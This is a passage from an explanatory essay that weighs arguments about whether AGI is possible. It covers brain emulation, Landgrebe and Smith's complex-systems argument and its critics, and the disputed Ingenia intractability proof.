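In March 2026 the American company Eon Systems announced that it had connected a model of this kind to a simulated fly's body, which could walk and groom itself. The map it used stops at the neck, but much of the control of a fly's legs lies in the nerve cord further down, so engineers had to supply that part separately. In November 2025 Japanese researchers and the Allen Institute, which Paul Allen founded, announced a much larger simulation. It ran a model of an entire mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex, so the researchers built the model from pooled data and average patterns of connection. It did not control an animal's behaviour. The simulation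 is evidence that computers can handle a brain of that size, but it doesn't show that anyone can copy one.

### What a wiring map leaves out

Suppose neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, which fires when its voltage rises by 10 units. If each raises the voltage by 6, C fires whenever A and B fire together. If B lowers the voltage instead, C never fires. A map of the connections alone looks the same in both cases. Software can often guess from the images used to make the map whether a synapse excites or inhibits, but the synapse's strength and how easily C fires are harder to determine. A map also records a dead animal's brain at a single moment, so it does not show how the connections would have changed with learning.

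Some signals between neurons do not travel along the wiring. In 2023 Francesco Randi and his colleagues at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded which others responded. The responses often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with. This is a large part of why researchers still have no complete simulation of the worm, four decades after its wiring was mapped.

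A copy might not need exact figures for all of the missing values. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that drives part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. They varied the strengths of the connections and the properties of the neurons. Several hundred thousand versions, some very different from one another, produced a rhythm like the real one. Most versions did not, so the wiring alone doesn't determine the behaviour, but an engineer would not have to find one exact combination. Myers's demand that biologists know "precisely and in complete detail" how each protein works before a simulation is attempted therefore looks too strict.

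Engineers can also fill gaps in a brain map by training a simulation based on it. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and his colleagues built a network from the mapped connections of part of the fly's visual system, left the neurons' unknown properties as parameters, and trained it to detect motion. The network then predicted responses that other laboratories had already measured in many types of real neuron. This method needs a task to train on. Detecting motion is easy to score, but nobody has an equally clear score for everything a human brain does.

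The brain is too complicated to copy with present methods. If an emulation has to include most of the chemistry inside each cell, measuring a human brain in enough detail may be impossible in practice. Nobody has shown that an emulation needs that chemistry, and the fly results suggest it doesn't, though a fly's brain is much simpler than a human's.

### Aircraft and birds

Copying a brain is only one way to build an intelligent machine. Aircraft have no feathers and do not flap their wings, yet they fly faster than any bird. Someone could also build a machine from scratch, a route that even Allen and Greaves allowed. The goal would then be functional equivalence, which means the same abilities by any means, and the builder could ignore what happens inside a neuron.

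The comparison with flight works only if we can describe the ability we want without mentioning the brain. That was easy for flight, since anyone could see whether a machine stayed in the air and went where the pilot steered it. It is much harder for intelligence in general. But aircraft do only part of what birds do. They can't land on a twig, for example, and don't need to in order to carry passengers. Likewise, an intelligence explosion needs only one skill, designing machines, which is fairly easy to test.

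The reply also assumes that another design would work and that people can find it. Inventors had good reason to be optimistic about flight because insects, birds and bats fly with quite different wings, but only one kind of brain has designed a computer. This isn't evidence that other designs are impossible, but it means that the success of aircraft alone can't show that one exists. Anyone who expects the other design to be a computer must also assume that some program can do the brain's work, whereas Landgrebe and Smith argue that no mathematics can capture a system of that kind.

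## Are complex systems such as the mind beyond mathematical modelling?

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argue in their 2022 book that nobody will ever write such a program. Their reason is that computers can only run mathematical models, and no mathematics can model a mind well enough. They kept their core argument in an expanded second edition in 2025. The AI researcher Walid Saba (2022) doubts their conclusion, but he wrote in a review that the book was "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI".

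The argument makes the blueprint premise more exact. On this view, engineers need a model before they can build a mind, meaning a mathematical description from which a computer can calculate how a system behaves. The ignorance premise then becomes the claim that people can never have such a model.

### The argument in eight steps

Rapaport, who works at the same university as Smith, reconstructs the book's argument roughly as follows:

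1. AI applies mathematics to modelling the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
4. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system well enough to predict what it will do.
5. So nobody can engineer a machine at least as intelligent as people.
6. So AGI is impossible.
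7. So an AGI more powerful than people is impossible.
8. So "The Singularity is impossible."

Most of the dispute is about steps 2, 3 and 4. Step 8 also assumes that a Singularity requires AGI, although a machine that was good only at designing machines might be enough for an intelligence explosion. Landgrebe and Smith answer that such a machine would need people's help, at least in the early stages, and that only an AGI could communicate persuasively enough to get it. This reply seems weak, because engineers who already want better machines don't need persuading to build them.

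Landgrebe and Smith distinguish technical, physical and mathematical impossibility, and say they mainly mean the mathematical kind. They give the halting problem as an example, and also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. But nature contains billions of intelligent brains and no perpetual motion machines. Landgrebe and Smith accept that these brains obey the laws of physics. Those laws therefore permit general intelligence, so the obstacle must lie in what people can find out or build.

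### Logic systems and complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith divide systems into two classes. A logic system is one whose behaviour equations can predict almost exactly, such as a clock. An engineer can consider a clock on its own, because little outside it affects how the wheels turn. A complex system is different, and the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven marks that the book gives:

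- It evolves. Parts come and go, and new kinds of part can appear, as when new kinds of company enter a market.
- Its parts interact in ways that depend on what they are. Mass and velocity are enough to work out how planets affect each other, but different proteins in a cell do quite different jobs.
- Several of the basic forces of physics act in it together, which the book calls force overlay.
- It is non-ergodic, so averages can be a bad guide to its course.
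- It is driven. A supply of energy stops it from settling down, as food does for an animal.
- It depends on its context, and the boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps moving.
- It is chaotic, which means that tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones.

Such a system has no stable phase space, which is the set of all the states it could be in. The possible positions in chess never change, but nobody listing the economy's possible states in 1900 would have included the price of a smartphone. A system can be complicated without being complex in this sense. A modern processor has billions of parts, but engineers can predict what it will do.

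Rapaport notices a problem with the definition. The book also describes complex systems as ones that nobody can model well enough to give the reliable predictions technology needs. If that is part of what "complex" means, step 4 is true by definition, but step 2 then assumes that nobody can model the brain this well, which is the point at issue. If "complex" means only having the seven marks, step 4 needs a proof. Step 2 becomes much more plausible, although Simon points out that researchers disagree about how chaotic a healthy brain is.

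The book offers a short proof of step 4. A computer is a logic system, so everything it runs is a process in a logic system. Landgrebe and Smith infer that any model it runs is a model of a logic system too. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, objects that this confuses a model with the thing it models. A map on flat paper can accurately describe a mountain. He thinks the book's real case is its long survey of existing kinds of model, in which Landgrebe and Smith find that each kind falls short for systems with all seven marks.

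### One gamble and two averages

In the latest defence of the argument, Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, place the lack of ergodicity at its formal core. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel histories. Rolling a die is like this. One person who rolls it six thousand times and six thousand people who each roll it once will both get an average close to 3.5. In symbols, a process X is ergodic in this sense if

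(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞.

The left side is the average of X over a single history of length T. The right side, E[X], is the average over all possible histories, weighted by their probabilities. In a non-ergodic process, the two sides differ or the left side does not converge.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player stakes £100 and tosses a fair coin repeatedly. Each head multiplies the player's money by 1.5, and each tail multiplies it by 0.6. After two tosses, the four equally likely results are £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, but three of the four results are losses.

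The gap between the average and the typical result widens with every round. Average wealth grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05. But a typical player gets about as many tails as heads, and a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, average wealth on a £100 stake is about £13,150 (£100 × 1.05^100), while a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has about 52p (£100 × 0.9^50).

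Only about 14% of players finish ahead. More than half of the average comes from the roughly one player in 62,000 who throws at least 71 heads. A researcher who recorded a thousand players would probably see none of them, and would badly underestimate the average. So the gamble does show one way that learning from a sample can go wrong.

However, non-ergodicity alone does not prevent a process from being simulated or learned. A few lines of code can simulate this gamble. The program starts with a wealth of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 for heads or 0.6 for tails, and repeats this for 100 random tosses. With enough simulated players, the results show the same gap between the average and the typical outcome. A program could also learn the gamble from examples. Although wealth is non-ergodic, every round uses the same two multipliers at the same odds, so a program given the results of single rounds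 would soon learn the rule, and the rule would never go out of date.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this and warn that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems", which lack its recurrent patterns. That is reasonable, since nobody has found two fixed multipliers behind the economy. But it also means that something other than non-ergodicity must make the program fail. Their claim must then be that complex systems contain no lasting regularities that a model could use, at any level of description, and the definition of ergodicity doesn't establish that.

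### When new cases differ from the old ones

Landgrebe and Smith connect non-ergodicity to machine learning through how engineers judge a trained system. Engineers can use statistics to relate the system's error on training examples to its error on future cases if both come from the same distribution, meaning the same source with the same frequencies.

Suppose a program that recognises cats gets 2% of 10,000 new photographs wrong, and that these were picked at random from a large collection. A standard theorem then gives 99% confidence that the program's error rate on the whole collection is below 3.5%. If its users switch to infrared cameras, the theorem no longer applies, because the new pictures come from a different distribution, a change called distribution shift.

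Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life always involves distribution shift, because people and their surroundings are complex systems that keep producing situations unlike any in the training data. Low error in training therefore "provides no guarantee as to future performance". Saba gives the example of self-driving cars, which engineers train on today's traffic. Once there are many such cars, their behaviour may change how everyone drives, and the training data would then no longer describe the traffic.

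They are right that the guarantee no longer holds, but this does not prove that the program will fail. The theorem is consistent with any error rate from 0% to 100% on the infrared pictures, so users have to test the program to find the actual rate.

The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law of gravity to make one successful prediction and one failed one. Newton had worked out the law from bodies that people could already see. In 1846 Le Verrier used it to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. In 1859 he used it to attribute an oddity in Mercury's orbit to another unknown planet, later named Vulcan, which does not exist. No theorem guaranteed that the law would hold in either case. It worked for Neptune, far from the original examples, because the same regularity held there, and it failed for Mercury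 because the law is slightly wrong there. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the solar system is close to a logic system, and that minds and societies have no such regularities, but they would have to support that claim about minds and societies separately.

People have no statistical guarantee in new situations either. Their brains are shaped by their own past and their ancestors' evolution, which are both finite samples from a changing world. Yet Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this intelligence. They also insist that the mind is entirely physical, so by their own account at least one physical system copes without a statistical guarantee. To exclude computers, they would need to show that the brain does something here that no program can do. The lack of a guarantee can't show this, because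 it affects brains and programs alike.

### Coping with a world that nobody can predict

Another version of the argument is about the environment instead of the brain. On this version, people cope with the world's many complex systems, but a machine could do so only if it had adequate models of them, which it can't have. Simon replies that "cope" is ambiguous. People don't cope if that means doing as well as someone who had adequate models of the weather and the stock market. Nobody knows whether it will rain on a particular street at three o'clock a month from now, and most investors fail to beat the market. If coping instead means what people actually do, such as packing both an umbrella and sun cream, nothing shows that a computer needs an adequate model to do the same. Simon thinks computer models of hurricanes, though far from perfect, are arguably the best tools people have for coping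 with hurricanes.

Rapaport makes a similar complaint, that Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to be perfect. This isn't entirely fair. As Simon reports, they call a model adequate if its errors don't matter for its purpose, and they define AGI partly as coping about as well as people do. But they sometimes apply a much higher standard. In a passage on self-driving cars that Rapaport quotes, they ask for "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof", which no human driver offers. A car that has fewer serious accidents than people do would be a good driver, even if it sometimes crashed in ways that people never would.

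There is also reason to think an intelligent machine *should* have incomplete models. Rapaport cites the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that every model has to ignore most of the world, because anyone who took account of everything could not act. A balloonist needs to know the temperature and pressure of the air in the balloon. A list of every molecule's position and speed would contain more information but would be useless for flying.

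Landgrebe and Smith accept that complex systems can be partially modelled, and even describe language models as partial models of a complex system that run perfectly well on computers. They need to accept this because they count all organisms and "all of inanimate nature" as complex. If no model of a complex system were useful, engineers could not design a bridge, and forecasters could not predict tomorrow's weather better than by guessing. The disagreement is therefore about how complete a model an intelligent machine would need. Landgrebe and Smith think intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function, and they point out that drugs which disturb only part of the brain's activity can seriously impair thought. But damage to part of a machine usually impairs it, whatever the design, so this doesn't show that a different design would need the same parts.

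### A hurricane or that hurricane

According to step 3, engineers have to emulate the human brain. Simon argues that even if this is true and the brain is as chaotic as Landgrebe and Smith believe, the chaos would rule out only one kind of emulation. Nobody can build a model that predicts to the minute when a hurricane now at sea will reach land, but meteorologists can build one that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, it may be impossible to build a copy of a particular person that would always make the same choices as she does, but an AGI only has to be another system with human-level intelligence.

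A simple calculation shows why chaos allows this. It takes a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and repeats. The gap between two nearby starting numbers roughly doubles at each step on average, so sequences that start a millionth apart are usually unrelated after about twenty steps. If x stood for something in nature, no realistic measurement would be precise enough to predict its value after a thousand steps. A program that starts from a slightly wrong number cannot forecast the original sequence for long, but it still produces a typical one, with the same spread of high and low values.

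Engineers may not need even that much likeness. Simon compares AGI to the drum machines of the 1980s, which could not reproduce a human drummer's small variations in timing, though people made music with them anyway. A critic who said it wasn't really music would have to explain why those variations were essential. Similarly, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that human-level ability depends on whatever a computer leaves out. Their book rejects other routes to AGI, but Rapaport finds no sufficient reason to think that the brain's structure is the only one that works.

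Landgrebe and Smith could still claim that an intelligent system must have the seven marks itself, even if it isn't a copy of a brain. Simon doubts that this would exclude computers. One of his examples is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. It uses a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules produce patterns that move, collide and build other patterns. Any laptop can run the game, even though mathematicians have proved that no program can work out, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out.

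The Game of Life has fixed rules and a fixed set of possible states, so Landgrebe and Smith could fairly call it a logic system. It still refutes the general idea that people can build only things whose behaviour they can predict. Simon's other main example is the training of a neural network. The network's parameters keep changing during training, and it can get stuck in different places depending on where it started, so one run is not representative of all runs. He also mentions neural organoids, which are small clusters of nerve cells grown in a laboratory. If any engineered thing has the seven marks, they do, although they are not computer programs.

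### No known mathematics

Step 4 depends a good deal on what mathematics might still achieve. Rapaport's general complaint is that the book claims a logical impossibility but supports it with the failure of known methods, and this fits some passages closely. One that Rapaport quotes says complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model". Showing that such systems are impossible to model also requires the premise that there are no other types.

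Landgrebe and Smith write that a new mathematics for complex systems would have to be an even greater advance than calculus, that nobody today has a proposal for one, and that great physicists who worked on such systems, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, concluded that it would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and observes that people before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about calculus. The physicists' judgement is some evidence that the problem is very hard, but it is not a proof of impossibility like the one for the halting problem.

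Rapaport also found the sentence "complex systems are algorithmic" in the textbook that Landgrebe and Smith treat as an authority on complex systems. Stefan Thurner, Rudolf Hanel and Peter Klimek, who wrote the textbook, reject the idea that such systems are incomprehensible by nature. This may help Rapaport less than it seems to, because they contrast algorithmic systems with those that physicists can describe by solving equations, and a system can follow rules step by step without anyone being able to discover the rules. But their view does mean that specialists in complexity do not generally use "complex" to mean "beyond mathematics".

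Saba finds Landgrebe and Smith's account of the limits of known mathematics convincing but rejects their conclusion that AGI is impossible, for two reasons. The first is that, as he puts it, "never" is a very long time. The second is that engineers can build systems they cannot model. In the programming language LISP, for example, a program can rewrite its own instructions while it runs. Ordinary computers run such programs, even though no general method can predict what all of them will do, for the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem. If Saba is right, Landgrebe and Smith's argument about mathematics could be correct without showing that AGI is impossible.

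Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous entry in the blog's review contest, argues that since people often build things they don't understand, the book's arguments may show that nobody can give formal guarantees about the safety of an intelligent machine, rather than that nobody can build one. The review also points out that the brain does much besides thinking, such as regulating the body, and that nobody knows how many of these processes an intelligent machine would need. It judges that the book draws very strong conclusions from "strong but leaky propositions".

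### The reply from universal approximation

Some defenders of AGI think the universal approximation theorem supports their case. George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved versions of it in 1989. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any margin of error above zero, there is a neural network with a single layer of units between its input and output that stays within that margin of the function everywhere in the region.

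A network can approximate the function x², for x between 0 and 1, with a staircase of small steps. Each unit acts as a switch that comes on when x passes a certain value and then adds a small amount to the output. About 100 such units keep the error within about 0.01, and 1,000 reduce it to about 0.001. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a system senses to what it does, it seems that a large enough network could reproduce it.

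Landgrebe and Smith name three gaps in this reply. The theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. It covers only a bounded region, while people meet an open-ended variety of situations. It also assumes a fixed function to approximate, and Landgrebe and Smith doubt that complex systems have one.

Their first two points are correct. The staircase illustrates the second, because at x = 10 all its switches are on and it outputs about 1, when the right answer is 100. The third is less convincing, because the right thing to say in a conversation may depend in a fixed way on what has happened so far, even though it changes from minute to minute. Similarly, a chess player can follow the same strategy in positions she has never seen. If the brain changes as it learns, the function can include a description of how it changes. Landgrebe and Smith could say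 that nobody will ever discover that function, but this would not mean that it doesn't exist.

### The reply from physics

A more ambitious reply begins with the Church-Turing thesis, which states that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, a stronger claim about nature now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. An ordinary computer can't simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. If the brain is a finite physical system, it seems to follow that a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does.

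Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. The first is that the principle is an unproved conjecture about physics. This is true, so the principle can't be used to prove that AGI is possible. But the sceptic claims that AGI is impossible, and the question stays open as long as the principle might be true.

Their second answer is more important. They claim that the equations governing a complex system, the values in them and the starting conditions "cannot be obtained". They do not claim that the system's behaviour is uncomputable once somebody knows the equations. Simulating a brain from basic physics would require the quantum state of every particle in it, as well as everything in the surroundings that exchanges energy or information with it, and nobody could measure all that.

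Their third answer is that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict the open world around it, and would produce only one history of a non-ergodic system. But a human brain doesn't contain a model that predicts the open world either, and one history of a human brain is one person's thoughts and actions. If engineers had an exact simulation of an intelligent person, connected to the world through cameras and a keyboard, they would already have AGI.

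The second answer considerably weakens the original claim. The book put AGI in the same class as the halting problem, which no program can solve even with unlimited information and computing power. In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith still call AGI "mathematically impossible", but they also say their position is compatible with a computer being able to simulate a brain in principle, and they refer to the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. Their position is therefore at most that AGI is impossible in practice. That would still rule out a Singularity if it were permanent, so the remaining question is why nobody could ever obtain a good enough model.

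The difficulty of measuring every particle can't settle this, because it concerns copying one particular brain in its smallest details, and a machine with the same abilities might not need such a copy. Landgrebe and Smith's broader reason is that they do not think the human mind can create mathematics that models complex systems as wholes, either directly or through training methods that produce enormous models such as language models. They base this opinion on a long survey of methods that fall short, but they have not proved it. Critics reply that a partial model might be enough, though they have not proved that one would be.

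Sceptics are right that nobody will predict in detail what a particular person will do years from now, and that nobody can guarantee that a trained machine will behave well in situations unlike its training. The first limit is a problem for anyone who hopes for a perfect digital copy of themselves, and the second for anyone who has to certify that a machine is safe. Neither prevents a machine from being as capable as people, who are equally unpredictable and can't be guaranteed to behave well either. To rule out such a machine, a sceptic would need to prove that no feasible training process could ever produce one.

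## Has it been proved that human-like intelligence cannot be learned from data?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that human-like intelligence cannot be learned from data. It argues that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. This means that it is possible in principle, but the resources required grow so fast with the complexity of the situations involved that no realistic amount would be enough.

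Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, they assume for the sake of argument that human cognition is a form of computation. On that assumption, some program that behaves like a person exists, and the question is whether machine learning could find it. If it couldn't, sceptics could answer the objection that trained machines can acquire abilities their makers do not understand.

### An engineer with perfect data

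The "Ingenia theorem" is named after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary AI engineer who works under much better conditions than any real one. Ingenia can keep drawing examples of what people do in different situations, all free of errors and irrelevant material, whereas real engineers mostly train on material taken from the internet without its context. Ingenia can also use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

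Van Rooij and colleagues call Ingenia's task AI-by-Learning. Given a size limit K and a way of drawing examples from a distribution D, the engineer has to find a program no longer than K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n), for situations s drawn from D.

The symbols have these meanings:

- D is the distribution of human behaviour. Each example drawn from it is a pair, a situation s and something a person did in it.
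- n is the length in bits of the description of a situation, which measures how complex the situations are.
- A(s) is what the learned algorithm does in situation s.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. The bars mean "the number of", so |B_s|/|B| is how often a random guess would be human-like.
- ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat random guessing.
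- δ(n) is how often the learning must succeed, since an unlucky draw of examples can spoil it.

The bar for success is very low. If two of eight possible behaviours are human-like in every situation, a random guess is right 25% of the time. An algorithm that was right 26% of the time would count as a success, even if the method produced such an algorithm only once in a hundred attempts. Formally, ε and δ only have to be "non-negligible", which means that as n grows they shrink no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. So 1/n² is acceptable but 1/2^n is not. When n is 1,000, the first is a millionth and the second is about 10^(−301).

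These generous conditions are meant to strengthen the result, because if the easy version of the task is intractable, the real one should be at least as hard.

### What makes a problem intractable

In complexity theory, a method counts as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³, where n is the size of the input. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while a method that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would take 40,000 years to finish those. When n is 120, n³ is still only about 1.7 million, but the slow method would take the same computer 42 billion years.

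Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any attempt to scale up to situations of human complexity would consume an "astronomical" amount of time and data. Their theorem is that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard, but it does not give a formula like 2^n for the resources needed, or specify how complex the situations must be before the amount becomes prohibitive.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. One example is whether there is a round trip through a given set of cities that is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. Finding such a trip may be very hard, but checking one only requires adding up the distances. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

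Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, an assumption they write as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that arguments of this type depend on this assumption, or on the slightly stronger one that methods using random numbers, with a small chance of error, would not be fast enough either. The Ingenia theorem needs the stronger assumption. This is not much of a weakness, since so much of computer science relies on similar assumptions.

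### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction. It shows that anyone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could use it to quickly solve a different problem that is already known to be NP-hard.

The other problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, has nothing in particular to do with people. Each example is a string x of n bits together with an answer y, which is 0 or 1. The solver also knows that one of two cases holds:

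1. Some efficient program of at most k bits always gives the right answer.
2. No program of at most k bits, however slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)).

Here δ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to the earlier δ(n). If it is 1/2 and n is 10,000, the best program in case 2 beats a coin toss by less than 10^(−30). The task is to say which case holds. Telling a perfect program from no useful program at all can be hard because the solver gets only examples, and a short program can produce answers that look random. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard.

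Now suppose somebody has a fast learner that solves AI-by-Learning. They could solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a "situation" and each y as a "behaviour", and run the learner on the examples to get a program.
2. Test the program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. Answer "case 1" if that program clearly beats 50%, and "case 2" if it doesn't.

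In case 2 the learner can't return a program that clearly beats chance, because none exists. In case 1 such a program exists, so the learner must find something better than chance with probability δ(n) on each run. Suppose one run in ten returns a program that is right 60% of the time. The probability that fifty runs all fail is then about 1 in 200, and 2,000 fresh examples per run are enough to tell 60% from 50% reliably. The procedure is fast if the learner is fast. So if Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, neither does AI-by-Learning.

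### Decoys

Engineers do produce AI systems in months rather than aeons. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that these systems cannot have solved AI-by-Learning and call them "decoys". In their view, the systems look human-like in loose tests but have failed stricter ones, and will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations" however much they improve.

They also argue that engineers can't get around the theorem by building language, perception and reasoning separately. Building the parts quickly and combining them quickly would be a fast way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

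Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest restated all this for psychologists in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They write that the Sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. In a footnote in the preprint, they allow that AI systems may predict or mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks", though not across all domains.

A companion result is about scientists instead of engineers. Against Professional Philosophy's *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025) describes how Patricia Rich and colleagues imagined a Dr. Conjectura, who tries to infer the processes behind people's behaviour, and argued that this inference is intractable too. Together, the two results would seem to rule out both main routes to AGI, which are working out how a mind operates and training a machine to behave like one.

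### Two distributions with one name

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the Ingenia proof, if valid, would also rule out learning that has already happened. The mathematics uses no facts about people. One could replace "AGI" with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, and the same steps would prove that no fast method can learn to do that, although a neural network did in 2012.

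Guerzhoy adds a task that is certainly easy, telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, in case a defender says that the network's designers were lucky with a problem that really is intractable. The proof would imply that a machine cannot learn this easy task either.

He traces the mistake to the use of D in two senses. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, the learner has to work on whatever distribution a Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. The only restriction is that a fast program could generate the examples, which still allows data that no person would produce. A learner could work very well on human behaviour and fail on such data.

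Neither reading of the theorem proves that human-like intelligence cannot be learned from data. If D may be any such distribution, the proof works, but AI-by-Learning is then the general problem of learning from examples, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some rules that are easy to follow are infeasible to learn. If D is human behaviour, AI-by-Learning is about learning to act like a human, but nobody has shown that Perfect-vs-Chance reduces to that problem.

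A problem can be hard in general but easy in a particular case. Guerzhoy uses the analogy of SAT, the problem of whether a list of conditions can all be true together. SAT is NP-hard, but if each condition has just two alternatives, a computer can solve it quickly by following chains of consequences. Suppose the conditions are "Ann comes or Ben comes" and "Ben stays away or Carl comes". If Ann stays away, Ben has to come, and then so does Carl. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is also NP-hard, but in 2006 a team of mathematicians found the shortest one through 85,900 points on a computer chip.

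Specialists make a basic distinction between learning from every distribution of examples and learning from a particular one. In *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica*, Hirahara and Nanashima write that the standard theory has two worst-case requirements. A learner must learn every function in a class, and it must do so for every distribution of examples. In another paper, they characterise the distributions of sequences from which a fast method can learn to make predictions. An engineer who wants human-like behaviour needs a method to succeed on only one distribution.

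No theorem of this form could apply to a single distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that a human-like program exists, so one possible "learning method" ignores the data and prints out that program. Real engineers can't use this method because they don't know the program, but Ingenia is supposed to have every possible method available without effort. The real difficulty is finding a good method, which the theorem assumes has already been done.

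The low standard for success leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a behaviour is a typed reply of 100 characters, each a letter or a space. There are about 10^143 such replies, almost all gibberish, so a random guess is practically never human-like. A program that always answered "sorry i do not understand", padded with spaces, would give a plausible human reply in perhaps one conversation out of a hundred. It would easily beat chance without having learned anything. Van Rooij and colleagues say that present AI systems fail to meet their low standard, but it is hard to see how any system could fail it for human behaviour. They might reply that my program's answer is not human-like in the sense they intend, but then they would have to explain that sense.

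### What a learner can take for granted

Some distributions are easier to learn from than others because a method can start with assumptions that suit them, called its inductive bias.

Suppose a rule assigns yes or no to every string of 20 bits, of which there are 2^20 = 1,048,576. If the rule is completely arbitrary, a learner who has seen the answers for 10,000 different strings knows nothing about the other 1,038,576. For any unseen string, exactly half of the rules that fit the examples assign yes, so no method can predict the answer better on average than tossing a coin.

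The no-free-lunch theorems state this in general form. Averaged over all possible problems, no learning method is better than any other.

Now suppose the learner knows that the rule either copies or inverts one of the 20 bits. Only 40 rules are possible, and each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong ones. After ten random examples, there is about a 96% chance that only one rule remains, in which case the learner knows the answers for all 1,048,576 strings.

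A bias can also be wrong. If the true rule is "yes when the number of ones is odd", each of those 40 rules is right exactly half the time, and a learner that considers no others will never improve. Trained networks sometimes fail in a similar way. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) reports cases in which they made no errors on new examples from their training distribution but did no better than chance on another.

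AI-by-Learning is less extreme than an arbitrary rule, because van Rooij and colleagues assume that some program of at most K bits succeeds. With that assumption, a limited number of examples can be enough to identify an accurate program. Suppose some program of at most 1,000 bits is always right. There are only about 2 × 10^301 programs of that size. Any given one that is wrong more than 1% of the time has less than a 10^(−305) chance of agreeing with 70,000 random examples. So any program of at most 1,000 bits that fits all the examples is almost certainly at least 99% accurate.

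Finding the right program by trying every one would take about 2 × 10^301 attempts. If that program is a good scrambler, as Turing's Manchester program may have been, nobody knows a much faster way to find it. A rule can therefore be short and quick to run but still infeasible to learn. The obstacle in the theorem is computing time, because a modest number of examples would be enough if time were unlimited.

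A good bias reduces the search as well as the amount of data needed. Guerzhoy notes that the network that learned ImageNet used convolution, which suits natural pictures. Human behaviour has plenty of structure too. For example, a record of people's chess moves must obey the rules of chess, so a learner can exclude a vast number of distributions from the start. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody knows which bias would suit human behaviour as a whole, and that nobody may ever find one. But as far as he knows, nobody has proved that finding one is mathematically impossible.

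### Could someone repair the proof?

Guerzhoy thinks a correct proof of this kind is conceivable but faces serious barriers. One is that it would need a precise definition of "human-like". To show that a hard mathematical problem reduces to learning human behaviour, somebody would first have to describe that behaviour mathematically.

Sceptics can't claim that nobody can define human intelligence exactly and also rely on a proof that requires an exact definition. Engineers don't need such a definition to train a machine on recordings of what people do.

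A sceptic might avoid having to define all human behaviour by finding one part of it that no method could learn. For example, people can follow instructions, and some instructions describe ciphers. If human behaviour includes carrying out any procedure, it seems to include the unlearnable ones.

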